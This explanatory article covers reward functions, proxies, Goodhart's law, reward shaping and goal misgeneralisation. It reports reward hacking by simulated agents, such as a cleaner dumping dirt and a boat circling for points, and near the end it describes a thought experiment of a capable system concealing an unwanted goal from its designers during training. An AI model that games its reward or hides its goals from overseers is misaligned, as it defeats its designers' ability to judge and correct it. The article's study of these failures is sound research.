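# Reward, cost and utility functions as performance metrics, and how mis-specified metrics lead optimisers astray

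## How a task is turned into a number to optimise

Reward, cost and utility functions are rules that turn behaviour, or its results, into a number. Engineers use these numbers to judge how well a system does a task, and also give them to computers to raise or lower. An *optimiser* is any procedure that searches for whatever scores best. It may be a learning algorithm that adjusts a neural network, an evolutionary search that keeps the best of many candidates, or a planner that compares routes. The optimiser works from the number alone, so if the number departs from what the designer intended, a competent search can produce behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted. Computer scientists call this *specification gaming*, or *reward hacking* when the number is a reward.

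### From a single step to a whole policy

In the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of their standard textbook on artificial intelligence, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe a toy world of two squares, A and B, each clean or dirty. A robot vacuum cleaner senses which square it occupies and whether there is dirt there. It can move left, move right, suck or do nothing.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The simplest sensible policy here is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. A policy may also involve chance, giving a probability for each action. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of situations and actions in one attempt at the task. One trajectory could begin with A is dirty, suck, A is clean, move right, B is dirty, suck, and continue until time runs out.

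Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out the score for such a task in layers. At the bottom is the *reward function*, which scores a single step:

R(s, a, s′)

Here s is the situation before the step, a is the action and s′ is the situation after it. One point for each load of dirt that the cleaner sucks up is a reward function. The next layer scores a whole trajectory, which the formulas write as τ. In *reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, this score is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over all the steps t:

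G(τ) = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The same policy can produce different trajectories, because the starting situation varies and because chance may enter along the way. So the top layer scores the policy π by the average return to expect from it:

J(π) = E[G(τ)]

Suppose the cleaner starts on square A each morning. On half of the mornings both squares are dirty, and on the other half only A is. The simple policy's return is 2 on the first kind of morning and 1 on the second, so its expected return, J, is 1.5. An engineer can't observe J directly, but can get an unbiased estimate by running the cleaner on many mornings and averaging the returns.

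The top layer matters most to a designer because J ranks all possible policies and so determines which count as best. Russell and Subramanian similarly note in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that a designer's control lies in choosing the program, which then produces the actions. They also explain that no real system reaches the theoretical ideal of maximising expected utility at every instant, because working out the best action takes time, and outside trivial environments there is never enough of it. Real optimisers instead return the best policy they can find. A robot may therefore behave badly because its score is poorly specified or because its search is weak, and its behaviour alone will often not show which.

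Different fields arrived at these layers separately and named them separately. The comparison below follows the one that Knox and colleagues draw.

| Field | Score of one step | Score of one trajectory | Score of a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Reward | Return | Expected return |
| Utility theory | (no usual term) | Utility | Expected utility |
| Planning and control | Cost | Cost | Cost |
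| Evolutionary search | (no usual term) | (no usual term) | Fitness |

A *cost function* is a score to minimise, and multiplying it by −1 turns it into a reward function. A *utility function* scores a whole outcome or trajectory, and its expected value ranks risky choices. A return is one kind of utility, calculated as the sum of rewards over the steps of a trajectory.

Other terms correspond less exactly to J. A *fitness function* is the score an evolutionary search uses to select candidates. In practice it may be the mean over a few trial runs, whereas J is a true expectation, so a mediocre candidate that happened to get easy runs can rank first. *Objective* usually means J together with the instruction to maximise or minimise it.

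A *loss function*, the most common term in machine learning generally, is the error score that a model learns to reduce on its data, such as the squared difference between predicted and actual house prices. Like a cost, it should be low. A model that predicts house prices from a fixed data set does not affect the data it sees next, but an agent's actions change the situations it faces, so it can steer towards those where reward is easy to get.

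### What the score leaves out

Russell and Norvig use a vacuum cleaner to show how a reasonable-looking measure can go wrong. Suppose we judge the machine by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. If it can empty its bag, it can do best by repeatedly dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again.

Suppose a ten-step shift begins on square A, with one load of dirt on each square. If the metric awards one point per load collected, the simple policy from above collects both loads and scores 2. A policy that stays on A and alternates between sucking and dumping scores 5, and never touches the dirt on B. As an improvement, Russell and Norvig suggest awarding one point for each clean square at each step. Under that measure, the simple policy scores 18 and the dumping policy scores 5, so the ranking reverses even though neither policy has changed.

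Russell and Norvig therefore advise basing the measure on the result the designer wants to see in the environment, rather than on a guess about how the agent ought to act. A cleaning agent, for example, should be scored on how clean the floor is, not on how much dirt it sucks up. Designers sometimes break this rule on purpose by adding extra reward for behaviour that looks helpful, a practice called *reward shaping*. Russell and Norvig also insist that the measure be based on the state of the environment rather than the agent's own opinion, since an agent that judged itself could reach a perfect score by deceiving itself. A cleaner scored by its own dirt sensor would do well if the sensor were taped over.

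The better measure, which awards points for clean squares, still ignores wasted movement. After the simple policy has cleaned both squares, it keeps shuttling between them until the shift ends and scores 18, the same as a cleaner that stops once both are clean. Russell and Norvig consider a penalty of one point for each move, which lowers the shuttling cleaner's score to 10 and the other's to 17. Knox and colleagues, repeating a phrase from earlier work by Dario Amodei and others, write that leaving an attribute out "implicitly expresses indifference" to it.

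Leaving an attribute out of the score is more or less harmless if it has no connection with the rest of the score. When the two compete, an optimiser will give up any amount of the missing attribute for a small gain in the score. Knox and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that earns utility for progress towards its destination, with nothing in the score for the passenger's experience. Hard acceleration and sudden jerks get the car there sooner without lowering its score.

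Every task in the following table has this structure. Knox and colleagues discuss the driving measure, and the other rows are simplified versions of common measures.

| Task | Intended outcome | A usual metric | One thing the metric leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | A safe, lawful and comfortable trip | Distance per collision | How severe each collision was |
| Video game | Finishing the level | Points | Whether the player ever reaches the end |
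| Program repair | A program that works | Share of tests passed | Faults that no test covers |
| Drug design | A compound that helps patients | Predicted binding to a target protein | Whether the compound is toxic |
| Translation | The same meaning in natural language | Word overlap with a reference translation | Good renderings in other words |
| Patient triage | The most urgent cases get care first | Average waiting time | Which patients did the waiting |

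The obvious remedy for an incomplete metric is to add what it leaves out, but for driving this takes a lot of work. Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and effects on the world outside the car. Distance per collision covers only progress and collisions. A designer who wants to include all eight must find a way to measure each one and then combine them into a single number, which means deciding how much extra fuel to burn to save a minute and how many minutes to give up to avoid a small risk of injury. Passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators will not agree on the answers, and the right weights may differ between regions. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure how well a utility function matches the interests of the people it affects.

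Another difficulty remains whatever attributes are listed, because different behaviour can produce the same average. Russell and Norvig give the example of two cleaners who achieve the same average cleanliness, one by doing a mediocre job all day and the other by cleaning energetically between long breaks. An owner may still care a good deal which cleaner they have. Russell and Norvig compare this with the choice between an economy where everyone lives in moderate poverty and one where some have plenty and others are very poor.

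### When one number can stand for a goal

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. This claim, called the *reward hypothesis*, underlies the field. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact conditions under which it holds.

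They start from preferences. A goal, in their treatment, is a ranking of possible histories, and since the world is uncertain it has to rank gambles over histories as well. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already found the four conditions, or axioms, under which a single utility number can represent such a ranking:

- *Completeness.* For any two gambles, the ranking puts one above the other or counts them as equally good. "These cannot be compared" is not an allowed answer.
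- *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Preferences do not run in circles.
- *Independence.* If A is better than B, then a coin flip between A and some third thing C is better than the same coin flip between B and C. The part that the two gambles share makes no difference.
- *Continuity.* If A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

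Continuity is where the actual numbers come from. Knox and colleagues use three outcomes for a car: it crashes, it stays parked, or it arrives. Give a crash the utility 0 and an arrival the utility 1. Then ask at what probability p of arriving, with a crash otherwise, a person would be torn between setting off and staying put. The utility of staying parked has to be

G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes) = p

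If a completed trip has a utility of 1 and a crash has a utility of 0, someone who would set off only if the chance of a crash were below one in a million is giving staying parked a utility of 0.999999. The weights in a utility function therefore set how much risk is acceptable, even if the designer didn't think about risk when choosing them.

The theorem shows that a ranking can be reproduced by the expected value of a utility function if and only if it satisfies all four axioms. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which can be chosen freely, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

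That gives a score for whole trajectories, but reinforcement learning needs one for each step. A simple solution is to reward each step by the amount it changes the utility of the history so far. However, Bowling and colleagues note that calculating this reward may require the entire past. Suppose the owner of the vacuum cleaner decides to reward it only for collecting dirt that has not been on the floor before. This would stop the dumping. But the latest step, in which a dirty square becomes a clean one, looks the same whether the dirt is fresh or recycled.

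For a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Take any two histories A and B and put the same step t in front of both. The gap in value between them may shrink, but only by a factor that depends on t and on nothing else:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)], with γ(t) between 0 and 1

When γ is 1, this means that somebody who faces two histories with equal probability does not mind which of them the extra step delays. When γ is less than 1 it is the familiar *discount factor*, which makes later rewards count for less. Given all five axioms, the utility of a history splits into a reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of what remains:

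u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

This is the sum of rewards that the hypothesis calls for, and Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms are necessary as well as sufficient. The representation is more restrictive than the one for utilities because the zero point can't be chosen arbitrarily. Adding a constant to the utility of every trajectory leaves preferences unchanged, but adding a positive constant to the reward for every *step* favours longer trajectories. For example, an agent that earns a point for each step it remains in a game has a reason not to finish it.

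Many goals that seem reasonable fail one of the conditions. The most common example is a rule with a hard limit. Suppose a taxi firm wants the highest fares it can get while keeping the average delay within five minutes. Plan A brings in 10 with a delay of 5 minutes. Plan B brings in 20 with a delay of 8 minutes, which breaks the limit, so the firm ranks A above B. Now suppose the firm flips a coin each day to choose between running its plan and staying closed, with no fares and no delay. Under this arrangement, plan A brings in an average of 5 with an average delay of 2.5 minutes, and plan B brings in 10 with a delay of 4 minutes. Both are within the limit, so the firm now ranks the mixture with B higher. This reversal violates independence, so no single utility function can reproduce the firm's ranking. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and cite Csaba Szepesvári's result that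 such limits do not in general reduce to a single reward.

Absolute priorities break continuity. If no amount of punctuality could justify any increase in the risk of death, no gamble between them breaks even and no finite weight can express the preference. Aversion to risk can break the fifth axiom. Bowling and colleagues imagine an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. If it dislikes variation enough, it should choose the number it did not receive, so that the total is always 1. The right choice then depends on earlier luck, which a reward based only on the latest step cannot reflect. Including the earlier draw in the description of the current situation fixes the problem in this case.

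Their framework also excludes goals that depend on what an agent would have done in situations that never arose. Preferences range only over what happens, so two policies that lead to identical histories must rank equally. A parent may prefer a car that *would* have braked for a child to one that would not, even if no child ever stepped into the road, but the framework does not count that preference as a goal.

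Defenders of the hypothesis can answer that some of these rankings are confused, and that a firm whose preferences flip on a coin toss should reconsider them. That reply is fair in the taxi firm's case but weaker against failures of completeness, where the complaint is that some values, such as justice and mercy, have no common scale. Bowling and colleagues do not claim to settle which goals people ought to have, and their theorem is best read as a list of the assumptions a designer makes by writing down a reward. The theorem also takes the ranking as given. Their algorithm builds a reward from a ranking that meets the axioms, but no designer has a complete ranking of every gamble over every possible history of a car journey. Designers have to work to a deadline from a rough idea and some things that are easy to measure.

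### Proxies, misspecification and Goodhart's law

The *true objective* is what the designer or the people affected want, even if no one has written it down. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for it. The amount of dirt collected is a proxy for a clean floor, and distance per collision is a proxy for safe driving.

A proxy always differs from the true objective somewhere, but many of the differences are harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, changes the scores but not the ranking of policies. The term *misspecification* is most useful when it means a difference between the written and true objectives that changes which behaviour scores best. Whether a difference does this depends partly on what the agent can do. If the vacuum cleaner cannot dump dirt, rewarding it for each load it collects works tolerably well, because it scores highest by collecting all the dirt there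 is. The formula is still flawed, but the flaw shows up only once the machine can exploit it. For a related reason, Knox and colleagues dislike the terms *reward hacking* and *specification gaming*, which imply that the agent is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed function that somebody else wrote.

The best-known statement about proxies used as targets comes from monetary economics. The British economist Charles Goodhart gives its history in *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. From the several measures of the money supply, each country picked the one that had so far shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart allows that the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 would have weakened them in any case, but he found it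 remarkable that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once policymakers lean on it as a means of control. He intended it as a humorous throwaway line and says he based it on only limited empirical observation. He connects it with the Lucas critique, the argument in economics that when a government changes its method of control, people change their behaviour, so relationships measured under the old method no longer hold. He thinks his own version is somewhat broader because it also covers the authorities. Once they have announced a target, they have an incentive to show that they have met it, and may ignore any manipulation of the figures that they notice.

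Most people now know the law in a different form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This wording came from outside monetary economics. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, a chapter on the history of accountability, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern then wrote the current version in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article about the auditing of British universities.

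Goodhart's original statement and the popular version make different claims. Goodhart was talking about a relationship between two quantities. In 1975 the money supply stopped predicting national income, and so was no longer useful for controlling inflation, but it was still as good a measure of money as before. The popular version leaves out the second quantity and concerns the quality of the measure itself. It is also much stronger. Goodhart said that regularities "tend to" collapse, while the popular version allows no exceptions and is surely false as a universal claim. Plenty of targets remain informative, particularly where the people or machines subject to them have few ways to change the number except by doing the job.

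Neither version explains why the link breaks. In Goodhart's story, banks and borrowers reacted to a policy. Part of the decline may also have been statistical, because a relationship chosen for looking best in past data will, on average, look weaker afterwards even if nobody reacts. In the vacuum cleaner example, nobody reacts, and the search simply finds a behaviour that earns more reward. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, observe that wide use has perhaps made the law's meaning ambiguous, and they distinguish several failures that go by its name. All of them involve *over-optimisation*, the use of a metric to the point where pushing it further is useless or harmful. Up to that point, a flawed metric can be useful. A cleaner that has learned only to suck up dirt serves its owner well, and the harm starts when the search finds that dumping dirt earns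 more reward.

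## Why agents are trained on something other than the performance metric

The owner of the vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt could have avoided the problem by rewarding it for the number of clean squares, which is how Russell and Norvig would judge it. But designers often can't give an optimiser the same number they use to judge the system, even though that is the natural choice, and sometimes they can but get better results with a different one.

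### Four things that can come apart

Suppose a firm makes robot vacuum cleaners. The true objective is what the owner wants, a clean and pleasant house. The performance metric, which the firm uses to judge its prototypes, is the share of floor squares that are clean at each step. While learning, a prototype earns a point for each load of dirt it sucks up, which its own sensor can detect immediately. The training objective is the sum of those points. The finished machine may pursue something different from all three. If every floor in the firm's test rooms was pale, so that dirt always showed up as a dark patch, the machine may have learned to suck at dark patches. That works in the test rooms, but in a house with a patterned rug, the machine will keep trying to clean the dark parts of the pattern.

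Errors can arise at each step from the owner's wishes to the machine's behaviour, and they need different fixes. If the metric ignores noise, the firm needs a better metric. If the machine can gain points by dumping dirt, the firm needs a different reward. The machine on the rug needs to train on more varied floors, and changing the metric or the reward won't help it.

The utility function that measures an agent's performance is separate from what the agent pursues, although people often speak of the agent as having a utility function. Russell and Subramanian place the utility function outside the agent, as part of the problem that the designer has to solve. An agent may contain an explicit copy, but they say that this is "by no means required". One of their examples is a machine that scans the address on each letter and sends the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. The designer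 wants accurate sorting, few rejected letters and no jams.

Suppose the machine has three rules for reading addresses. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and their recommendations have expected scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If each letter has to leave within six seconds, a theorem of Russell and Subramanian's implies that the best program runs only the five-second rule. That program reads an address and picks a bin without referring to accuracy, rejects or jams, even though it is the best program for a score calculated from them.

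A learning algorithm uses the score to adjust a policy, but the finished policy is a rule for acting that may not include the score. To find out what the policy pursues, people have to study how it behaves or how it works inside.

### Why the metric is hard to learn from

For many tasks the most direct metric is whether the agent succeeded, with 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) note in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that a reward which matches the task exactly is often *sparse* in this way, and that designers rarely train on it because it gives an agent so little to learn from. If a robot has to make 20 correct moves in a row, with four to choose from each time, an untrained robot that moves at random will succeed about once in a trillion attempts. Every other attempt scores 0, so a robot that got the first 19 moves right learns no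 more than one that went wrong at the start.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise in their standard textbook that a reward should specify what the agent is to achieve, not how. Booth and colleagues point out that Sutton and Barto depart from this advice themselves when they give one of their agents a bonus for exploring. Frequent rewards don't always help. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a penalty of 1 for every step the agent spends away from the goal. This gives the agent feedback at each step but no hint of which way the goal lies.

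Other metrics can be computed every time but don't show how to improve. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It is usually trained by *gradient descent*, which works out whether slightly increasing each weight would make the score better or worse, then moves all the weights slightly in the better direction. This fails for accuracy, the share of items that a classifier labels correctly. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats and dogs by giving each label a probability and choosing the higher one. If a small change in the weights raises the probability of the right label from 0.51 to 0.52, the classifier still chooses the same label, so its accuracy doesn't change. Accuracy changes only when a probability crosses one half, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

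Designers therefore train on a *surrogate loss*, a smooth error score that stands in for the metric. A common choice for classifiers is *log loss*, which depends on the probability p that the classifier gives to the right label:

loss = −ln p

The loss is 0 when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Moving p from 0.51 to 0.52 lowers it from 0.673 to 0.654, so gradient descent has something to work with. The loss and the metric can still disagree about which classifier is better, as they do for these two, each tested on ten photographs:

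| Classifier | Probability given to the right label | Accuracy | Mean log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 on all ten | 100% | 0.67 |
| B | 0.99 on nine, 0.01 on one | 90% | 0.47 |

Classifier A has a log loss of 0.67 on every photograph. Classifier B has a log loss of 0.01 on each of nine photographs and 4.61 on the tenth, for a mean of 0.47. An optimiser that minimises log loss would choose B, even though A is more accurate.

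Accuracy isn't obviously the right metric here. A labels every photograph correctly but by a very narrow margin, so a little blur might change all ten labels. But B is almost certain of something false, which could be dangerous if somebody relies on its probabilities. The designer's problem is only that the number used in training can improve while the number people will judge by gets worse.

On average, log loss is lowest when the classifier gives each label its true probability given the photograph, and choosing the more probable label then gives the highest possible accuracy. The same ideal classifier therefore ranks first on both the surrogate and the metric, but the two rank some imperfect classifiers differently, and in practice all the candidates are imperfect.

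Other metrics are too slow to use in training. A bilingual reader is the best judge of a translation, but if training requires a million scored translations and each takes a minute to read, one reader would need nearly two years without a break, and the next system would need a new set of scores. Developers can save the readers for the final evaluation and train on a measure that a computer can calculate instantly, such as word overlap with a reference translation.

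### Why a limited agent may need a different reward

In each of these cases the designer would train on the metric if that were practical. But *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) showed in simulations that a different reward may do better even when the metric takes no effort to measure and is available at every step.

They separate the reward from which an agent learns from a fitness function by which the designer judges its whole life, including the time it spends learning. The designer picks a reward r and puts the agent into an environment drawn at random from some range. The agent learns from r, which produces a history h, and the fitness function F scores that history. The *optimal reward* is the one with the highest average fitness:

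r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)], where h is the history of an agent learning from r

The agent searches for behaviour that earns reward, while the designer searches for a reward that leads to fit behaviour. The definition does not require r* to resemble F.

Their Hungry-Thirsty world is a six-by-six grid divided by walls into four rooms joined by gaps. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, and the corners vary between environments. The agent can move, eat or drink, but it can't eat while it is thirsty. Eating relieves hunger for one step. Drinking relieves thirst, which then returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step, so one drink lasts about ten steps. Fitness rises by one for every step on which the agent is not hungry, and drinking does not raise it directly.

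Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each of which gave a fixed value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The agents used *Q-learning*, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward will follow from each action in each situation, and they lived for 75,000 steps. The best of the rewards compares with fitness as follows:

| Agent's condition | Fitness per step | Best reward found |
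|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

Agents trained on a reward that copied fitness, positive when the agent was fed and zero otherwise, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suspect this was because the reward had no negative values. An agent's value estimates start close to zero, so a small negative reward for each hungry step soon makes the actions it has tried look worse than those it hasn't, and it explores. A reward without penalties doesn't encourage exploration in this way.

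The gap of 0.04 between the two hungry conditions also matters. It makes being both hungry and thirsty slightly worse than being only hungry, so the agent gets some credit for drinking before it reaches the food. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward had a penalty of this kind, but the size had to be about right. Under some of the other rewards, the agents were thirsty far less often but ate too seldom, because the reward for not being thirsty was too large. The odd-looking difference between 1.0 and 0.5 probably means little, since the agents were rarely in either condition.

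In a second experiment, the agent had to open boxes to get food, and in one version there was no food for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward made a half-open box less unpleasant than the usual state of hunger. Agents with this reward spent the foodless period opening boxes, so they were ready when the food arrived. Psychologists would call this behaviour play, or intrinsic motivation. Singh, Lewis and colleagues conclude in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that such rewards differ from ordinary ones only by degree, in how directly they relate to success.

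Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) conclude in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a separate reward helps when it makes up for an agent's limits. They simulated a bird in a small grid with three corridors and a worm at the end of one. Whenever the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of a different corridor. The designer's score counted the worms it ate. The bird chose its moves by planning a fixed number of steps ahead, so when the worm was further away than that, every move looked equally good. The alternative reward added a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently in its current square, which made it search the corridors systematically.

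With no planning, the bird moved at random, so the bonus made no difference. With eight steps of planning, it could foresee a meal from anywhere, and the designer's own score was already the best reward. Between those extremes the bonus helped a lot, and at some planning depths it helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

In another of their experiments, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but could see the worm only when standing on the same square:

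| Bird | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Learns from the designer's score | 0.0000086 |
| Moves at random | 0.0060 |
| Learns from the best reward with the bonus | 0.0745 |
| Also remembers where it has already looked | 0.1153 |

The bird trained on the designer's own objective did about 700 times worse than chance. The best reward gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward separate from the designer's objective. Similarly, the two scores in the classifier example both favour the ideal candidate but rank imperfect ones differently.

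These worlds are tiny, and the researchers could run thousands of simulated lives to find the best reward. They also needed the designer's score throughout, because they used it to choose among the rewards. Training an agent on a separate reward therefore still requires a good metric.

A reward that makes up for one learner's weaknesses may also not suit any other learner. Booth and colleagues tested this in a version of Hungry-Thirsty with attempts of 200 steps, drawing on a set of 5,196 rewards. They varied the discount factor, the speed of learning and the algorithm, and found that the resulting reward rankings were largely uncorrelated. One reward, with values of −1, −0.5, 1 and 0 in the order of the table above, did well with a discount factor of 0.8 and badly with 0.99. Keeping an old reward after upgrading the learning algorithm is therefore risky, even if the reward worked well before.

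### Reward shaping

The bonuses for drinking and for novelty are examples of reward shaping. Singh and Sorg and their colleagues found these bonuses by automated search, but most designers write theirs by hand and adjust them by trial and error. In a study by Booth and colleagues, more than half of the experts who used trial and error produced a reward that failed to encode the task.

For example, suppose an agent starts five steps from a goal in a corridor. An attempt ends when the agent reaches the goal or has taken 100 steps, and reaching the goal earns 10 points. Since an agent that wanders at random may take a long time to find the goal, the designer adds 1 point for each step forward. Walking straight to the goal now earns 15 points, 5 for the steps and 10 for arriving. Pacing back and forth for the whole attempt earns 50, because half of the 100 steps are forward. An agent that can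 keep track of time can earn 62 by pacing for 94 steps and then walking to the goal.

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998 while teaching a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They rewarded the bicycle for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward on half of each circle. The best-known such case is a boat in a racing game that went round collecting points and never finished the race.

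The corridor has a simple repair, which is to charge 1 point for each step back. Pacing then earns nothing, and the direct walk still earns 15. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general rule behind this repair. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. Then make the bonus for moving from s to s′ depend only on the change in potential:

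F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. Leave discounting out for a moment by setting γ to 1, and add up the bonuses along a path through states s₀, s₁ and so on to sₙ:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

In the sum of bonuses along a route, the potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. On a loop, the first and last states are the same, so the total is zero and the agent gains no bonus by going in circles, however long the loop is.

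With discounting, the bonus at step t counts for γᵗ times its face value, and the same cancellation leaves γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Suppose that the potential is zero once an attempt has ended, or that the attempt runs for ever and γⁿ shrinks away to nothing. The bonuses then add up to −Φ(s₀), and the shaped return G′ differs from the original return G by that amount alone:

G′(τ) = G(τ) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot control where it starts, so shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies the same. From any later state s, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s) whatever the agent does next, so shaping does not change the best action there either. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal.

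The condition about the end of an attempt is easy to miss. In the corridor, let the potential be minus the number of steps left to the goal, so that it is −5 at the start and 0 at the goal. The direct walk scores 10 plus a bonus of 5. The pacing agent runs out of time, and if the potential counts as zero at that moment, it also receives a bonus of 5. Shaping therefore raises the two scores from 10 and 0 to 15 and 5, which leaves the gap between them unchanged. The failed agent's bonus is needed, although it looks perverse, because without it an agent that ended four steps along the corridor would score more than one that ended at the start, whereas in the original task both score 0.

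Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any change to the reward that does not take this form may alter the best policy, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant. An ad hoc bonus may still be harmless in a particular case, such as one point for each step forward when the agent cannot turn round.

The theorem holds for any potential, but a good one makes learning much faster. The ideal potential is the true value of each state, which is the expected return from that state under the best policy. With that potential, the best action in every state has a shaped value of zero and any worse action has a negative one, so the agent only needs to consider its next step. Designers don't know the true values, since finding them amounts to solving the task, but a rough estimate may be good enough. Klassen describes a grid world where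 each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds 80% of the time. A reasonable potential for this world is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

This kind of shaping has limits. Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, in Q-learning, it has exactly the same effect as changing the initial estimates. They add a similar result for *policy gradient* methods, which adjust a policy directly by making actions more likely when high returns follow them. The bonuses that follow an action add up to minus the potential of the state where the agent took it, whichever action it chose. So the bonuses don't change the average adjustment, but they can make individual adjustments noisier. Gupta and colleagues report settings in which potential-based shaping often made performance significantly worse.

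Their alternative is a program that adjusts how the designer's extra reward is blended with the original one, and judges each blend by how well the resulting agent does on the original reward alone. If the extra reward misleads the agent, the program can reduce that reward's weight to zero. Devidze's *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) similarly treats leaving the best policy unchanged as only one of three goals for a designed reward. The others are that people can interpret it and that it is informative for the learner.

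Potential-based shaping also cannot correct a reward that was wrong to begin with, because it preserves the original ranking of policies. If the vacuum cleaner's reward already favours dumping dirt, a well-chosen potential may only help the vacuum cleaner discover dumping sooner.

### When the reward is right and the goal is wrong

The cleaner on the patterned rug has a different problem from the gap between metric and training objective discussed so far. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) calls it *goal misgeneralisation*. The system's skills carry over to new situations, but the goal it learned does not generalise as the designer hoped, so it competently pursues the wrong thing. This can happen even when the reward is correct.

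In the paper's main example, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert in the same environment always visited them in that order, and the agent learned that following the expert earned reward. After training, the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe that reward.

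The reward function was correct throughout, and it penalised visiting the spheres in the wrong order during the test. In training, though, following the expert always meant visiting the spheres in the right order. Both rules therefore earned the same reward, and the agent had no reason to learn one over the other. A more careful reward function would not have helped, but some training with unreliable companions probably would have.

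Goal misgeneralisation is a specific case of an old problem, which is that models often fail on data unlike their training data. Here the agent still navigated well and kept pace with its leader, whereas an agent that had simply lost its skill would have blundered about. The word "goal" needs more caution, because the test shows only that the agent was not pursuing the right order for its own sake. It doesn't show whether the agent was following the expert, anything red or anything that moved.

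Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gopher, a language model. They gave it ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknowns and included questions about their values before the answer. Gopher could handle expressions with one or three unknowns. When an expression had no unknowns, it still produced a needless question, such as "What's 6?", before answering.

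Shah and colleagues then consider a far more capable system that pursues an unwanted goal and knows that its designers will penalise it for showing this. During training it would behave just like a system with the intended goal, so any reward based on behaviour would be the same for both. This thought experiment assumes the system's awareness from the outset, and they leave open how likely goal misgeneralisation is in practice.

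*Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, argues more generally that training an agent with reward does not necessarily make it want reward. Turner therefore rejects the inference, which people often make, that a clever enough agent would try to seize control of whatever hands out the reward. In a policy gradient method, reward determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces whatever the agent has just done. He compares reward to a chisel, which shapes a statue without being its subject. A cleaner trained on points for removing dirt may learn a rule about dirt and no notion of points, in which case it would go on cleaning if someone unplugged the counter. If the cleaner never pressed a button for free points during training, then training would never have reinforced pressing it.

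Turner's argument is sound as a warning against inferring a system's goal from its reward function. Russell and Subramanian's observation that an agent need not represent the designer's utility function supports it, as does the example of the agent that kept following the anti-expert even as it lost reward. But there are serious replies to the stronger conclusion that trained agents will not seek reward.

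Some agents are built to aim at reward. The birds that Sorg and colleagues simulated choose each move by looking ahead and adding up the reward they expect, so reward is the target of their search. Turner's argument applies best to agents that learn a policy directly and don't make this calculation.

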